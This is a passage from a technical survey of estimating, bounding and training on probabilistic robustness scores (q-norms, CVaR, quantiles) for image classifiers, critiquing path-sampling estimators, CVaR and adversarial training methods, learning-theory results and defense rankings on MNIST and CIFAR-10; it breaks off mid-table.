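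Rice and colleagues treat flips, rotations, rescalings and crops as non-differentiable, so for these they use random-walk Metropolis instead. The sampler proposes a random change to the transformation's parameters and, with a uniform μ and symmetric proposals, accepts it with probability min(1, (L_new/L_old)^t). At t = 0 it accepts every proposal inside the allowed range. At t = 100 it accepts a proposal that lowers the loss by 10% about three times in 100,000. Rice and colleagues take 20 steps at each grid point and keep only the last.

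HMC takes m × K gradient steps per input, where K is the number of leapfrog steps (Rice and colleagues write L). They used 100 × 20 = 2,000 steps on MNIST and 50 × 10 = 500 on CIFAR-10, matching the number of draws they used for plain sampling. However, a gradient needs both a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a leapfrog step takes perhaps three times as much computation as a plain draw. But one path can serve several exponents. Gelman and Meng point out that the draws from part of a path estimate the change in log z over that part, so the first tenth of a path to q = 1,000 also gives an estimate at q = 100.

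The step size α and the variance σ² need careful tuning, as Rice and colleagues acknowledge and as Mukherjee and Vats stress for HMC in general. Path sampling makes tuning harder because the force on the particle is proportional to t. Near a smooth peak of log L, the largest stable step is proportional to 1/√t, so the largest step that is stable at t = 10 is ten times too large at t = 1,000.

### Two cases with known answers

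Suppose the loss is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when δ is drawn from μ. Then z(t) = 1/(t + 1), the q-norm is (q + 1)^(−1/q), and g(t) = −1/(t + 1). At q = 100 the q-norm is 0.955.

Replacing each sampled log loss with its exact expected value g(t_i) isolates the error from the grid. This noiseless path gives 0.806 with five grid points and 0.944 with 50. Random variation in 50 independent draws would add an error of about 2%.

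Plain sampling does better than path sampling on this problem because high losses are common enough that searching for them doesn't help. Half of E[L^100] comes from losses above 0.993, which have a probability of 0.7%, so 500 draws contain three or four of them on average. The resulting estimate is typically within 0.3% of the true q-norm.

The linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights gives the opposite result. If the loss is the absolute output shift in standard deviations, it is close to the absolute value of a standard normal variable, whose q-norm at q = 100 is 6.09. Plain sampling with 500 draws again misses the large shifts that dominate the q-norm and gives only about 3.1. A noiseless path with 50 points gives 5.95, and independent draws would add a random error of about 3%.

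Both calculations assume perfect draws from every p(δ | t). They measure the formula and the grid, not the sampler.

### Coarse grids

In the uniform example, g rises from −1 at t = 0 to −0.04 at t = 25. With five points, the first draw has a weight of one fifth, although it represents only a narrow interval near zero. Masrani, Le and Wood (2019), in *The Thermodynamic Variational Objective*, found a similar curve when they trained a generative model of handwritten digits. It often rose sharply from t = 0 and then became almost flat.

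An uneven grid handles this better. *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence* (Friel, Hurn and Wyse, 2012) uses grid points proportional to (i/n)^5, which are denser near zero, and applies the trapezoidal rule. In the uniform example, five such points give 0.935, compared with 0.866 for five evenly spaced points under the same rule.

Gelman and Meng derive the best density for drawing t independently, which is proportional to the root mean square of the log loss at each t. For the uniform example, this density puts half of the draws below t = 9. With 50 draws, each weighted to compensate for the uneven density, the typical error falls from 1.9% to 0.7%.

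Friel and colleagues also correct the trapezoidal rule for curvature, using the variance of the log losses at each grid point. They tested the correction on a regression for the strength of pine wood, where the exact answer is known. With n = 10, the ordinary rule was too low by 0.66 on the log scale, and the corrected rule was too high by 0.10. With n = 20, the error was 0.16 for the ordinary rule and 0.004 for the corrected rule. The correction added less than 1% to the running time.

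But the correction is unreliable on a very coarse grid. With five evenly spaced points in the uniform example, it gives 1.46, even though no loss exceeds 1. It also needs several draws per grid point to estimate a variance, whereas the algorithm of Rice and colleagues takes one.

### Chains that lag behind

The target distribution changes every time t increases. *New Estimation Approaches for the Hierarchical Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model* (2018), a study of models of human decision-making, warns that the sampler must converge at every value of t. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues use only one HMC proposal per grid point. With 50 grid points, t rises by about 2 between proposals at q = 100 and by about 20 at q = 1,000.

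When the chain lags behind its target, the estimate is too low because the draws come from an earlier target with lower losses. If every draw in the uniform example came from the target five grid points earlier, the noiseless estimate with 50 points would fall from 0.944 to 0.855.

The damage can be much greater when the high losses lie in a small separate region. In the earlier example, the loss is 10 on a region of probability 10^−9 and 0.05 elsewhere. Around t = 3.9, the region's share of p(δ | t) rises from 10% to 90% while t increases by only 0.83. On a grid with a spacing of 2, most of the probability can therefore move into the region between two neighboring points. Gradients help the chain reach the region only if the loss increases toward it. A chain that never reaches it gives an estimate of 0.05, while the true q-norm at q = 100 is 8.1.

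### Losses near zero and the zero-one loss

A geometric mean is sensitive to very small values. If 49 of 50 losses equal 3 and the last is one millionth, the geometric mean is 2.2. Such values are most likely early in the path, because the draws at t = 0 come from μ and a confident network can have a very small cross-entropy on ordinary noise. Rounding can also produce a loss of exactly zero, which makes the whole estimate zero. Two changes reduce the problem: taking more draws near t = 0 with less weight on each, and computing log L directly from the logits in higher precision.

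The method fails with the zero-one loss. If the classifier errs with probability p, then z(0) = 1 but z(t) = p for every t > 0, so z jumps at t = 0, although the derivation assumes z is differentiable. For every t > 0, the target is μ restricted to the errors, where log L = 0. A chain that reached the errors would therefore contribute only ones to the geometric mean, whatever p is, and any draw without an error would make the mean zero.

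The tilted loss has no such jump. If we replace L^t by exp(tL) in the derivation, the slope of log z is the mean loss under the new target, so the tilted loss at t is the average of these mean losses along the path from 0 to t. This works in principle for the zero-one loss, but that loss still has no gradient, and the splitting methods from the previous section suit rare errors better.

### Bounds from the rising integrand

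Differentiating g once more gives a useful check. As Friel and colleagues show in the Bayesian setting,

g′(t) = E[ (log L)² ] − ( E[ log L ] )² = Var[ log L ],

with all expectations under p(δ | t). A variance is never negative, so g can only rise. Over each grid interval, the value of g at the left end is therefore too low on average and the value at the right end too high. The average of g over all grid points except the last gives a lower bound on log ‖L‖_q, and the average over all except the first gives an upper bound. Masrani and colleagues use both bounds for generative models, and *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) uses a one-sided sum for distributions over the weights of neural networks.

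For the uniform loss at q = 100, where the true value is 0.955, the noiseless bounds and estimates are:

| Grid points | Lower bound | Geometric mean of all points | Trapezoidal rule | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.806 | 0.866 | 0.980 |
| 50 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.962 |
| 500 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.956 |

On an evenly spaced grid, most terms of the two sums cancel when one subtracts them, and the gap on the log scale is

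( g(q) − g(0) ) / (m − 1).

The gap between the upper and lower bounds depends on q only through g(q), which cannot exceed the log of the maximum loss. For an image with a typical loss of 0.001 under random noise and a maximum of 18, a grid of 50 points keeps the upper bound within a factor of 18,000^(1/49), or 1.22, of the lower bound, even at q = 1,000. If a path estimate for such an image is wrong by a factor of two, the grid is not the main cause.

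These bounds hold for exact values of g, but sampled values give only estimates of them. A chain stuck in a low-loss part of the box lowers both estimates.

### Forward and backward chains

Lartillot and Philippe note that the chain can also run from the final distribution down to the first. If the chain lags on the way down, it samples from targets with higher losses, so its estimate tends to be too high. In the uniform example with 50 points and a lag of five, the upward path gives 0.855 and the downward path 0.977. *Make the most of your samples*, a paper on models of sequence evolution, measures error by splitting the path into 20 parts, running each part in both directions, and adding up the absolute differences.

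Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, give this check a firmer basis through a related method, annealed importance sampling. For the problem here, a single upward chain with draws δ_1, …, δ_m on the even grid estimates z(q) by

w = L(δ_1)^h · L(δ_2)^h · … · L(δ_(m−1))^h, where h = q/(m − 1).

The q-th root of w is the geometric mean of all the losses except the last. It differs from the estimator of Rice and colleagues only by omitting that loss.

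The expected value of w is exactly z(q), however badly the chain mixes, as long as the first draw comes from μ and every move leaves its own target distribution unchanged. The guarantees for plain sampling therefore also hold here. With probability at least 95%, the geometric mean is at most 20^(1/q) times the true q-norm (1.03 times at q = 100), and its expected value is at most the true q-norm.

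A downward chain gives the matching upper bound if we leave out the draw at t = 0 instead of the last one. However, the chain has to start from an exact draw from p(δ | q), and *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) states the same requirement for its upper bounds. Grosse and colleagues can meet it on data they simulate from the model, but say they know of no way to get accurate upper bounds on real data. Nobody has an exact draw from p(δ | q) for a neural network at high q either.

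A practical substitute is to start the downward chain at the perturbation PGD finds, run it for a while at t = q, and then lower t. If the upward chain has missed a region PGD can reach, the two estimates will probably disagree. The downward estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound, because the chain may stay trapped in a region too improbable to affect the q-norm, or both chains may miss a region that matters. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since Grosse and colleagues mention that very different algorithms can give nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth.

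### Results on images

Rice and colleagues compared the two estimators on one batch of CIFAR-10 images and a standard network, with up to 5,000 iterations each. An iteration was one draw for plain sampling and one leapfrog step for path sampling. At q = 1, both estimates converged to the same value at a similar rate. At q = 100, they separated quickly, and the path estimate was much higher. The plain estimate cannot exceed the largest loss sampled, so we would expect a gap if the path sampler works. But the true q-norm is unknown, so we cannot tell from the plot how close the path estimate came to it.

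The experiment with flips, rotations, rescalings and crops allows a stricter test. It uses the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and averages the results over three runs. The second network had corruption training on the same transformations.

| Network | Estimator | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Plain sampling | 0.450 | 2.268 | 3.687 | 3.865 | 5.625 |
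| Standard | Path sampling | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
| Corruption training | Plain sampling | 0.191 | 0.800 | 1.246 | 1.300 | 2.021 |
| Corruption training | Path sampling | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

At q = 1,000, the path estimate is 87% of the highest loss in the Metropolis chains for the standard network and 85% for the other network. Rice and colleagues conclude that path sampling can capture the whole range of scores even without gradients.

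The comparison gave path sampling 20 times as many network evaluations as plain sampling. Plain sampling used 500 draws per image, while path sampling took 20 Metropolis steps at each of 500 grid points, or 10,000 evaluations. With so few parameters to vary, 10,000 plain draws might have removed part of the difference between the two methods.

The path estimates at q = 1,000 are also almost certainly too low. Even if losses within 1% of the maximum had a probability of one in a trillion, the q-norm would be at least 0.99 × (10^−12)^(1/1000), or 96% of the maximum, which is 5.42 for the standard network. A smaller probability is hard to imagine, because only the angle and the scale vary continuously, while the flip has two settings and each crop at most five. The grid can explain little of the shortfall, because the gap between the lower and upper bounds with 500 points is under 2% for an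 image with a typical loss of 0.001 and a maximum of 5.6. So the chains must have spent much of the path below the highest losses.

One reason may be that the proposals are too wide. Rice and colleagues draw the change of scale from a normal distribution with a spread of 0.5, but the allowed range, 0.9 to 1.1, is only 0.2 wide. If these draws are changes to the current scale, most would move it out of the range.

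### Is a higher estimate a better one?

Rice and colleagues treat the higher of two estimates as the more accurate, and in their abstract they describe the path estimates as "substantially better" than those from random sampling. The premise is sound for plain sampling at high q, because large overestimates are unlikely. They don't prove it for path sampling, where a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. If an uphill search such as PGD replaced the sampler, most of the losses in the geometric mean would soon be near the maximum at every q. For the standard network on the box, the estimate at q = 1 could be close to 18, when the true value is about 0.45.

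Most of the missing argument comes from annealed importance sampling. If the chain starts from μ and every move is valid, large overestimates at high q are improbable for path sampling too. Rice and colleagues also include the last loss, but this weakens the argument only slightly. If the last loss is ten times the geometric mean of the others, including it in a path of 50 points raises the estimate by 4.7%. So the higher of two valid estimates for the same classifier at q = 100 is usually closer to the true value.

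This makes it fairly safe to tune the sampler by choosing settings that give high estimates. If 100 settings are tried on one image, the chance that any of the geometric means exceeds the true q-norm by more than a factor of 2,000^(1/q) is at most 5%. That factor is 1.08 at q = 100. At q = 1 it is 2,000, which is too large for the bound to be useful, but plain sampling is accurate there anyway. The table is consistent with this, since the path estimates at q = 1 are slightly lower than the plain ones for both networks.

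The guarantee depends on correct code and is lost if the code leaves out the acceptance step, uses the wrong energy in it, or starts from a PGD perturbation. A good first test is to check that the estimate agrees with plain sampling at q = 1. Rice and colleagues find this agreement on the box, where both methods give 0.453 for the standard CIFAR-10 network. However, this test would not detect a faulty step size at t = 100, because the path for q = 1 never goes beyond t = 1.

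The premise also does not extend to comparisons between classifiers. Suppose two networks have true q-norms of 5 and 4, but the sampler works so much worse on the first that it estimates 2 and 3. The worse network then ranks first. A defense that hides its gradients could cause this, as it does with PGD. Before trusting a ranking at high q, a tester should check each network separately, using longer chains and downward chains that start from the strongest available attack.

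## Training a classifier on these scores

A tester can run thousands of network evaluations on one image. Fewer are practical during training, because every update changes the network and every batch needs a new estimate of the score. The q-norm and CVaR methods below use only 20 to 50 perturbations per image.

In most of the methods, the gradient of the score with respect to the network's weights is a weighted sum of the gradients of the losses at individual perturbations. The methods therefore differ mainly in which perturbations they use and how much weight they give each one.

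| Training method | Source of perturbations | Weight of a perturbation with loss L |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption training | random draws from μ | equal |
| q-norm, random draws | random draws from μ | proportional to L^(q−1) |
| CVaR training | random draws from μ | equal above a threshold, zero below |
| Entropic value-at-risk training | random draws from μ | proportional to exp(tL), with t fitted to ρ |
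| PGD adversarial training | gradient search | one perturbation per image |
| AT-PR | gradient search and boundary search | one perturbation per image |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | gradient search with slight noise | one per image, proportional to exp(−0.001 L) |

### Training on the q-norm

Rice and colleagues trained MNIST networks on two estimates of the q-norm over a box of radius 0.3: the plain estimate from 50 random draws, and the path estimate from 25 grid points with two leapfrog steps each, which gives the same number of iterations. They then scored all the networks with longer paths (lower is better).

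| Training estimate | Score at q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, q = 10 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 | 3.722 |
| Random, q = 100 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.388 | 1.261 | 3.492 |
| Random, q = 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 | 3.488 |
| Path, q = 10 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 | 5.012 |
| Path, q = 100 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.816 | 2.613 |
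| Path, q = 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 1.646 |

At high q, path training does clearly better than training on random draws. Among networks trained and scored at q = 1,000, the path-trained one scores 0.684 and the one trained on random draws scores 1.268, where lower is better. At q = 10, random draws do better, with a score of 0.058 compared with 0.075 for path training.

The random-draw networks for q = 100 and q = 1,000 are almost identical. At both exponents the sample q-norm is close to the largest sampled loss, so both networks trained almost entirely on the worst of 50 random draws.

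The result at q = 10 may come from the way the path estimate enters training. Differentiating (1/q) log E[L^q] with respect to the network's weights gives

∇ log ‖L‖_q = E_δ∼p(·|q) [ ∇ log L(δ) ],

so the exact gradient needs draws only from the last distribution on the path. If automatic differentiation treats the draws as fixed, the gradient of the geometric mean averages ∇ log L over the whole path instead, including the early draws that are close to random noise. Path training for q = 10 would then put less weight on high losses than its label suggests.

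The path-trained network for q = 1,000 has the best score in every column, even at q = 1. With 25 grid points, t rises by about 42 between proposals, so the sampler can hardly follow its changing target. Rice and colleagues suggest that HMC still helps with so few iterations because it follows the gradient with some noise. If so, the method has much in common with adversarial training. A network trained adversarially with PGD scored 0.187 at q = 1,000, far better than the path-trained network's 0.684. The path-trained network did slightly better at q = 10 (0.045 against 0.048) and clearly better at q = 1 (0.024 against 0.039).

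Rice and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10, but a reasonable estimate needed so many samples that training took too much computation, and they got only preliminary results. They do not settle how best to estimate the integral during training. Robey and colleagues later used this method as a baseline, training CIFAR-10 networks with q chosen from 10, 100 and 1,000.

### CVaR training

Robey and colleagues want a classifier with a low quantile score, but the quantile is hard to minimize directly, so they minimize CVaR, its tightest convex upper bound. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula expresses CVaR as a minimum over a threshold α. This inner problem is convex for any network, while PGD's search for the worst perturbation is not guaranteed to be convex.

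For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw M perturbations of each image from μ and compute their losses.
2. Count the losses that are at least α, and call the number k. Compute the slope g = 1 − k/(ρM) and replace α with α − η_α g, where η_α is a step size. Each image has its own α.
3. Repeat the first two steps T times with new draws.
4. Update the network along the gradient of Σ max(L_i − α, 0)/(ρM), averaged over the batch.

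The second step moves the threshold toward the quantile, and only losses above the threshold affect the network.

Robey and colleagues used M = 20 and η_α = 1, and found that more than ten threshold steps brought no significant gain. With these settings, the threshold α can overshoot when ρ is small. At ρ = 1%, ρM is 0.2, so a step raises α by 4 if one loss is above it and lowers it by 1 if none are. Both changes are larger than most losses of a well-trained network. If α starts at 0, all 20 losses lie above it and the first step raises it to 99. Nine more steps lower it to 90, which no ordinary loss reaches, so the image contributes nothing to the weight update. Sorting the 20 losses would avoid the problem, because it gives the exact threshold for the sample.

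They chose the training value of ρ by cross-validation from eight values between 0.01 and 4, and were surprised that larger values tended to give better quantile accuracy. They suspect that training is unstable at small ρ. But values above 1 do not describe a tail. At these values the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula has no minimum, because lowering the threshold α always lowers the total, so the algorithm can only move α down. Once α is below all the losses (immediately, if it starts at 0), every perturbation counts equally and the update is 1/ρ times the gradient of the mean loss. "CVaR training" with ρ above 1 then becomes corruption training with M draws per image and a smaller step.

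The PGD baseline that Robey and colleagues use on CIFAR-10 takes ten attack steps and one training step, or 11 forward and 11 backward passes per image. CVaR training with M = 20 needs at least 20 forward passes and up to 20 backward passes, and ten threshold steps need 200 forward passes. These counts cast doubt on their claim that the method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. However, the random draws can run in parallel, whereas PGD steps must run one after another.

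### Entropic value-at-risk and AT-PR

PRASS, a 2024 method, uses entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) instead of CVaR. EVaR replaces CVaR's abrupt cutoff with smooth exponential weights, so every draw contributes. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues group PRASS with corruption training and CVaR training as risk-based training, because all three minimize a statistic of the loss over random perturbations.

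This difference can disappear when there are few draws. If ρ is at most 1/M, the sample EVaR and the sample CVaR both equal the largest loss. With 20 draws per image, this holds for every ρ up to 5%. For the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, the largest of 20 random shifts averages 1.9% of the worst possible shift, so neither method would train on anything close to the worst case.

AT-PR, from 2025, uses gradients to find harmful perturbations. It runs PGD from several starting points, explores the decision boundary around the results, and picks the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. The network then trains on that example. *PRBench* calls the method a hybrid because it keeps the form of adversarial training but aims to reduce the share of perturbations that cause errors.

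For a linear classifier, AT-PR and PGD can choose different perturbations. PGD goes to the corner of the box where the loss is highest. If the region of errors must be a smaller box inside the original one, the center of the largest such region lies between that corner and the point halfway to it from the original box's center, so AT-PR would train on a milder perturbation. In so many dimensions, though, the width of a region is a poor guide to its probability.

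### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

The newest method, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026), aims to lower the probability of error when μ is a Gaussian around the image. It draws perturbations from a density proportional to μ(δ) exp(c·L(δ)), which favors high losses. It samples with Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps with small random moves. In the update, it multiplies each loss by a weight proportional to exp(−βL) so that extreme losses count less.

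If β equals c, the weights exactly cancel the preference for high losses. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that the gradient then converges to that of the mean loss under μ as the number of perturbations of one image grows. In this ideal case, the method is therefore an indirect form of corruption training. Their lower bound on robustness, which motivates the method, uses relative entropy but reduces to Markov's inequality for the mean loss. This is the same kind of bound on the error probability that the q-norm gives at q = 1.

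The practical version uses one perturbation per image, compares weights across a batch of 256 images, and sets c = 0.42 and β = 0.001. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir show that, with exact sampling and large batches, this amounts to training on the tilted loss at t = c − β = 0.419 while giving less weight to images whose neighborhoods have high losses. This tilt is mild enough that classifier A from the earlier comparison still ranks ahead of B.

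The weights hardly vary. A loss of 20 gets 98% of the weight of a loss of 0. In an ablation on CIFAR-100 with the strongest noise, adding the weights raised accuracy from 63.98% to 67.12% for one network and changed it from 59.83% to 59.78% for another. Such small differences in weight probably did not cause the three-point gain, which may come from variation between training runs.

The sampler also departs from the theory by adding too little noise. With the published step size of 0.3, Langevin sampling from the intended density needs noise with a standard deviation of √0.6, or about 0.77, but Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir use 0.001. This effectively makes the procedure a gradient search for a perturbation with a high loss and a small Euclidean length. The proofs assume exact sampling, so they do not explain the results of the method as it was run. The search takes 100 steps per image, ten times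 as many as the PGD baseline, and an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes about seven minutes on one RTX 5090 GPU.

### Learning from a finite number of examples

Even with perfect optimization, the classifier that does best on a finite training set may not be the best on new data. Learning theory studies how many training examples are needed to make it close to the best. The results below are for two-class problems with the zero-one loss. The complexity of a family of classifiers is usually measured by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

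Robey and colleagues construct a problem in which the quantile score needs fewer examples than the worst-case score (their Proposition 4.2). They take eight inputs with separate neighborhoods and one classifier for every pattern of eight bits. The classifiers agree almost everywhere, but each errs on a tiny patch in neighborhood i only if its ith bit is 1. The patches of one classifier have a total probability of at most ρ₀ = 1%. A worst-case test fails any input whose neighborhood contains a patch where the classifier errs, so the eight inputs can pass and fail in all 256 combinations. A quantile score with ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀ is unaffected by the patches, so it is the same for all the classifiers.

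In general, the number of training examples needed is proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀) for the worst-case loss and constant for the quantile. Robey and colleagues call this saving exponential, but it grows slowly as ρ₀ shrinks. Reducing ρ₀ from 1% to one in a million raises the number of inputs in the construction only from 8 to 21.

An example shows that the quantile can be easier to learn than the worst case, but Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) prove in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that it can also be just as hard. They add to every neighborhood a patch of probability exactly ρ on which all the classifiers err. This patch uses up the whole tolerance, so any further patch of errors, however small, makes the input fail. The result holds for every ρ below 1, even with uniform perturbations in a ball and a VC dimension of at most 1.

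The result concerns proper learners, which must return a classifier from the given family, as gradient training of a fixed network does. For any number of training examples, there is a family and a data distribution for which some classifier in the family has zero quantile loss, but with probability at least 1/7 the proper learner still returns one that fails on more than an eighth of the inputs.

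The proof depends on the quantile loss jumping from 0 to 1 at an error probability of ρ. Raman and colleagues show that proper learning works whenever the VC dimension is finite and the loss is a function of the error probability p with bounded slope. The learner only has to minimize the average loss on the training set. One of their examples is min(p/ρ, 1), which is the CVaR of the zero-one loss. Its maximum slope is 1/ρ, and the number of examples in their bound grows roughly as 1/ρ², so reducing ρ from 10% to 1% multiplies that number by about 100. As ρ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst-case loss and the bound grows without limit.

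The theorem does not directly cover the q-norm of the zero-one loss, p^(1/q), because its slope is infinite at p = 0. But making the curve flat below p = ε^q bounds the slope and changes the curve by at most ε. A classifier can therefore still be learned to within an error of order ε, although the resulting bound on the number of examples grows roughly as ε^(−2q). At q = 10 and ε = 0.1, ε^(−2q) is 10^20, which is far more examples than any data set could supply.

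Raman and colleagues also make proper learning work again for the quantile by changing the comparison. The learner trains at a stricter tolerance ρ*, and its competitors are judged at ρ* too, but the learner itself is tested at the larger ρ. The proof uses a loss that slopes between the jumps at ρ* and ρ, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(ρ − ρ*)².

Setting ρ* = 0 gives a guarantee for worst-case training. For any fixed μ, a classifier that minimizes the worst-case error on a large enough training set has a quantile error at most slightly above the lowest worst-case error in the family. The learner does not need to know μ. The guarantee is weak if every classifier in the family has a high worst-case error. It also assumes exact minimization, which PGD does not provide.

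### When an optimal classifier exists

The same jump causes trouble even with unlimited data. In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) study which two-class classifier is best when it can divide the input space in any way. They begin with a flaw in the quantile score, which can give a classifier zero loss even when it gets the original image wrong, as long as it gets enough of the perturbations right. This can happen when a thin spike of the region assigned to the wrong class reaches the image.

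To remedy this, they score each input by the larger of its clean loss and its quantile loss. For the zero-one loss, the total is the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that fail under perturbation. They interpret the second part as a kind of length of the decision boundary, so training penalizes long boundaries. For neural networks, they propose the larger of the clean loss and CVaR.

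Bungert and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier exists, with or without the remedy, if the loss is a concave, non-decreasing function of the error probability p. The CVaR loss min(p/ρ, 1) and the q-norm p^(1/q) both meet this condition. For the quantile, they prove existence only for soft classifiers, which can output a probability between 0 and 1, as networks with a softmax output do.

They illustrate the difficulty with two images of different classes whose neighborhoods overlap. Let ρ be 0.9 times the share of each neighborhood that lies in the overlap. A classifier can cut the overlap into thin stripes and give half of it to each class. Both images then have an error probability below ρ, so the quantile loss is zero. Thinner stripes do equally well, but their limit is an answer of one half throughout the overlap, which a hard classifier cannot give. Rounding that answer gives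 the whole overlap to one class, which pushes the other image's error probability above ρ. Optimal classifiers still exist in this example, but the usual existence proof, which takes the limit of better and better classifiers, does not work.

CVaR removes the incentive for stripes. If stripes give each class half of the overlap, each of the two images has a loss of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, for a total of 1.11. If a simple boundary gives one class the whole overlap, the losses are 1 and 0, for a total of 1. CVaR therefore favors the simple boundary, while the quantile score favors the stripes because they fail on neither image and the simple boundary fails on one. CVaR is easier to optimize than the quantile, but it can prefer a different classifier.

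Shrinking ρ does not always turn CVaR training into adversarial training either. Bungert and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on μ, the lowest achievable CVaR tends to the lowest worst-case error as ρ shrinks. But the classifiers that minimize CVaR may differ from those that minimize worst-case error. A uniform μ gives any single point probability zero, so the limiting classifier can be wrong at a training image, even with their remedy. Mixing nearby data points into μ, so that they have positive probability, rules this out.

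## How defenses rank as q rises

Rice and colleagues made the main comparison of defenses by q-norm. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained one network with standard training, one with corruption training and one with PGD adversarial training. They scored the networks on random perturbations from a box of radius 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. They also attacked each network with PGD, using 100 steps on MNIST and 50 steps from each of ten starting points on CIFAR-10. The q-norms below are path-sampling estimates, and lower is better.

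| Data set | Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corruption | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |
| MNIST | Standard | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| MNIST | Corruption | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
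| MNIST | PGD | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training ranks last at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first from q = 100 on. Its score rises by only 9% between q = 1 and q = 1,000, while the score for corruption training grows almost eightfold and the score for standard training elevenfold.

On MNIST, PGD training ranks second at q = 1 and first by q = 10, and it beats standard training at every q. Corruption training beats standard training at every q on both data sets. Three of the six pairs in the table therefore change order as q rises, and all three include PGD training.

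The six MNIST networks that Rice and colleagues trained on q-norm estimates fit the same pattern. Among all nine MNIST networks, the PGD-trained network ranks eighth at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first at q = 100 and above. The network with path training for q = 1,000 ranks first at q = 1 and q = 10 and second at higher q. The network with standard training ranks last throughout.

Rice and colleagues describe a clear tradeoff between classifiers that optimize different metrics. This fits PGD training and corruption training, since corruption training does better at low q and PGD training does better at high q. It fits the other networks less well, because on MNIST all six networks trained at higher q have a lower mean loss over random perturbations than the corruption-trained network, even though corruption training minimizes that loss.

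### Where the swaps happen

The four tested exponents are far apart, but an inequality narrows down where the CIFAR-10 networks change places. Write S(q) for the average q-norm over the test images. If a < q < b and θ is the number for which 1/q = (1 − θ)/a + θ/b, then

S(q) ≤ S(a)^(1−θ) · S(b)^θ.

Hölder's inequality gives this bound for each image, and applying it again extends the bound to the average over images. For standard training at q = 3, with a = 1 and b = 10, θ is 0.741 and the upper bound is 0.453^0.259 × 0.841^0.741 = 0.716. PGD training scores at least 0.733 at the same q, so standard training is still ahead.

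By the same calculation, standard training stays ahead of PGD training until q is at least 3.3. Applying the inequality to q = 10, between a smaller exponent and 100, gives a lower bound on the standard training score at the smaller exponent. That bound passes 0.734 at q ≈ 9, so standard training and PGD training swap places somewhere between q of about 3.3 and 9. Corruption training and PGD training swap places between about 14 and 54.

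These limits assume that the estimates are accurate. If path sampling underestimates the corruption-trained network's loss at q = 100, the second swap could occur below q = 14.

### The estimator can reverse the order

Plain Monte Carlo sampling gives a different winner on CIFAR-10 at high q. With 500 draws per image, the estimates are:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
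| Standard | 0.453 | 0.787 | 1.153 | 1.216 |
| Corruption | 0.405 | 0.532 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.761 |

With plain sampling, corruption training leads at every q, scoring 0.756 against 0.761 at q = 1,000. With path sampling, it is far behind at the same q, at 3.140 against 0.796. Someone who used only plain sampling would conclude that the best defense against random noise is also the best defense near the maximum, although the corruption-trained network has a PGD loss of 14.240, against 1.411 for the other network.

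A larger q would not have fixed this, because a plain estimate cannot exceed the largest loss in the sample. That loss averages about 0.761 for the corruption-trained network and between 0.761 and 0.766 for the PGD-trained one. The corruption-trained network's losses vary more over the box, so with more draws its largest sampled loss would probably exceed the PGD-trained network's. Which network wins at q = 1,000 under plain sampling therefore depends on the number of draws.

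Path sampling has errors, but they are unlikely to account for the reversal. Large overestimates are improbable at high q if the sampler works as intended, so the true score of the corruption-trained network at q = 100 is probably not much below 1.490. The sampler may have underestimated the PGD-trained network's score, but no q-norm can exceed the maximum loss. If PGD came close to that maximum, the network's true score is at most about 1.411 at any q, still the lower score. The margin at q = 100 is small, and a stronger attack that raised the loss by 6% would remove it. At q = 1,000, the ranking would change only if PGD had found less than half of the maximum loss.

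The two estimators rank the defenses in the same order except on CIFAR-10 at the two highest exponents, where they disagree about corruption training and PGD training. Both put PGD training ahead of standard training on CIFAR-10 at q = 10, a swap caused by perturbations common enough to appear in a few hundred random draws. Random sampling almost never finds the perturbations that make PGD training and corruption training swap places.

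### What corruption training gains

Corruption training always ranks ahead of standard training, but the size of its lead depends on q. The next table shows how much lower its score is than that of standard training, as a percentage. The last row is from a separate test by Rice and colleagues that used flips, rotations, rescalings and crops, with a network given corruption training on those same transformations.

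| Perturbations | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
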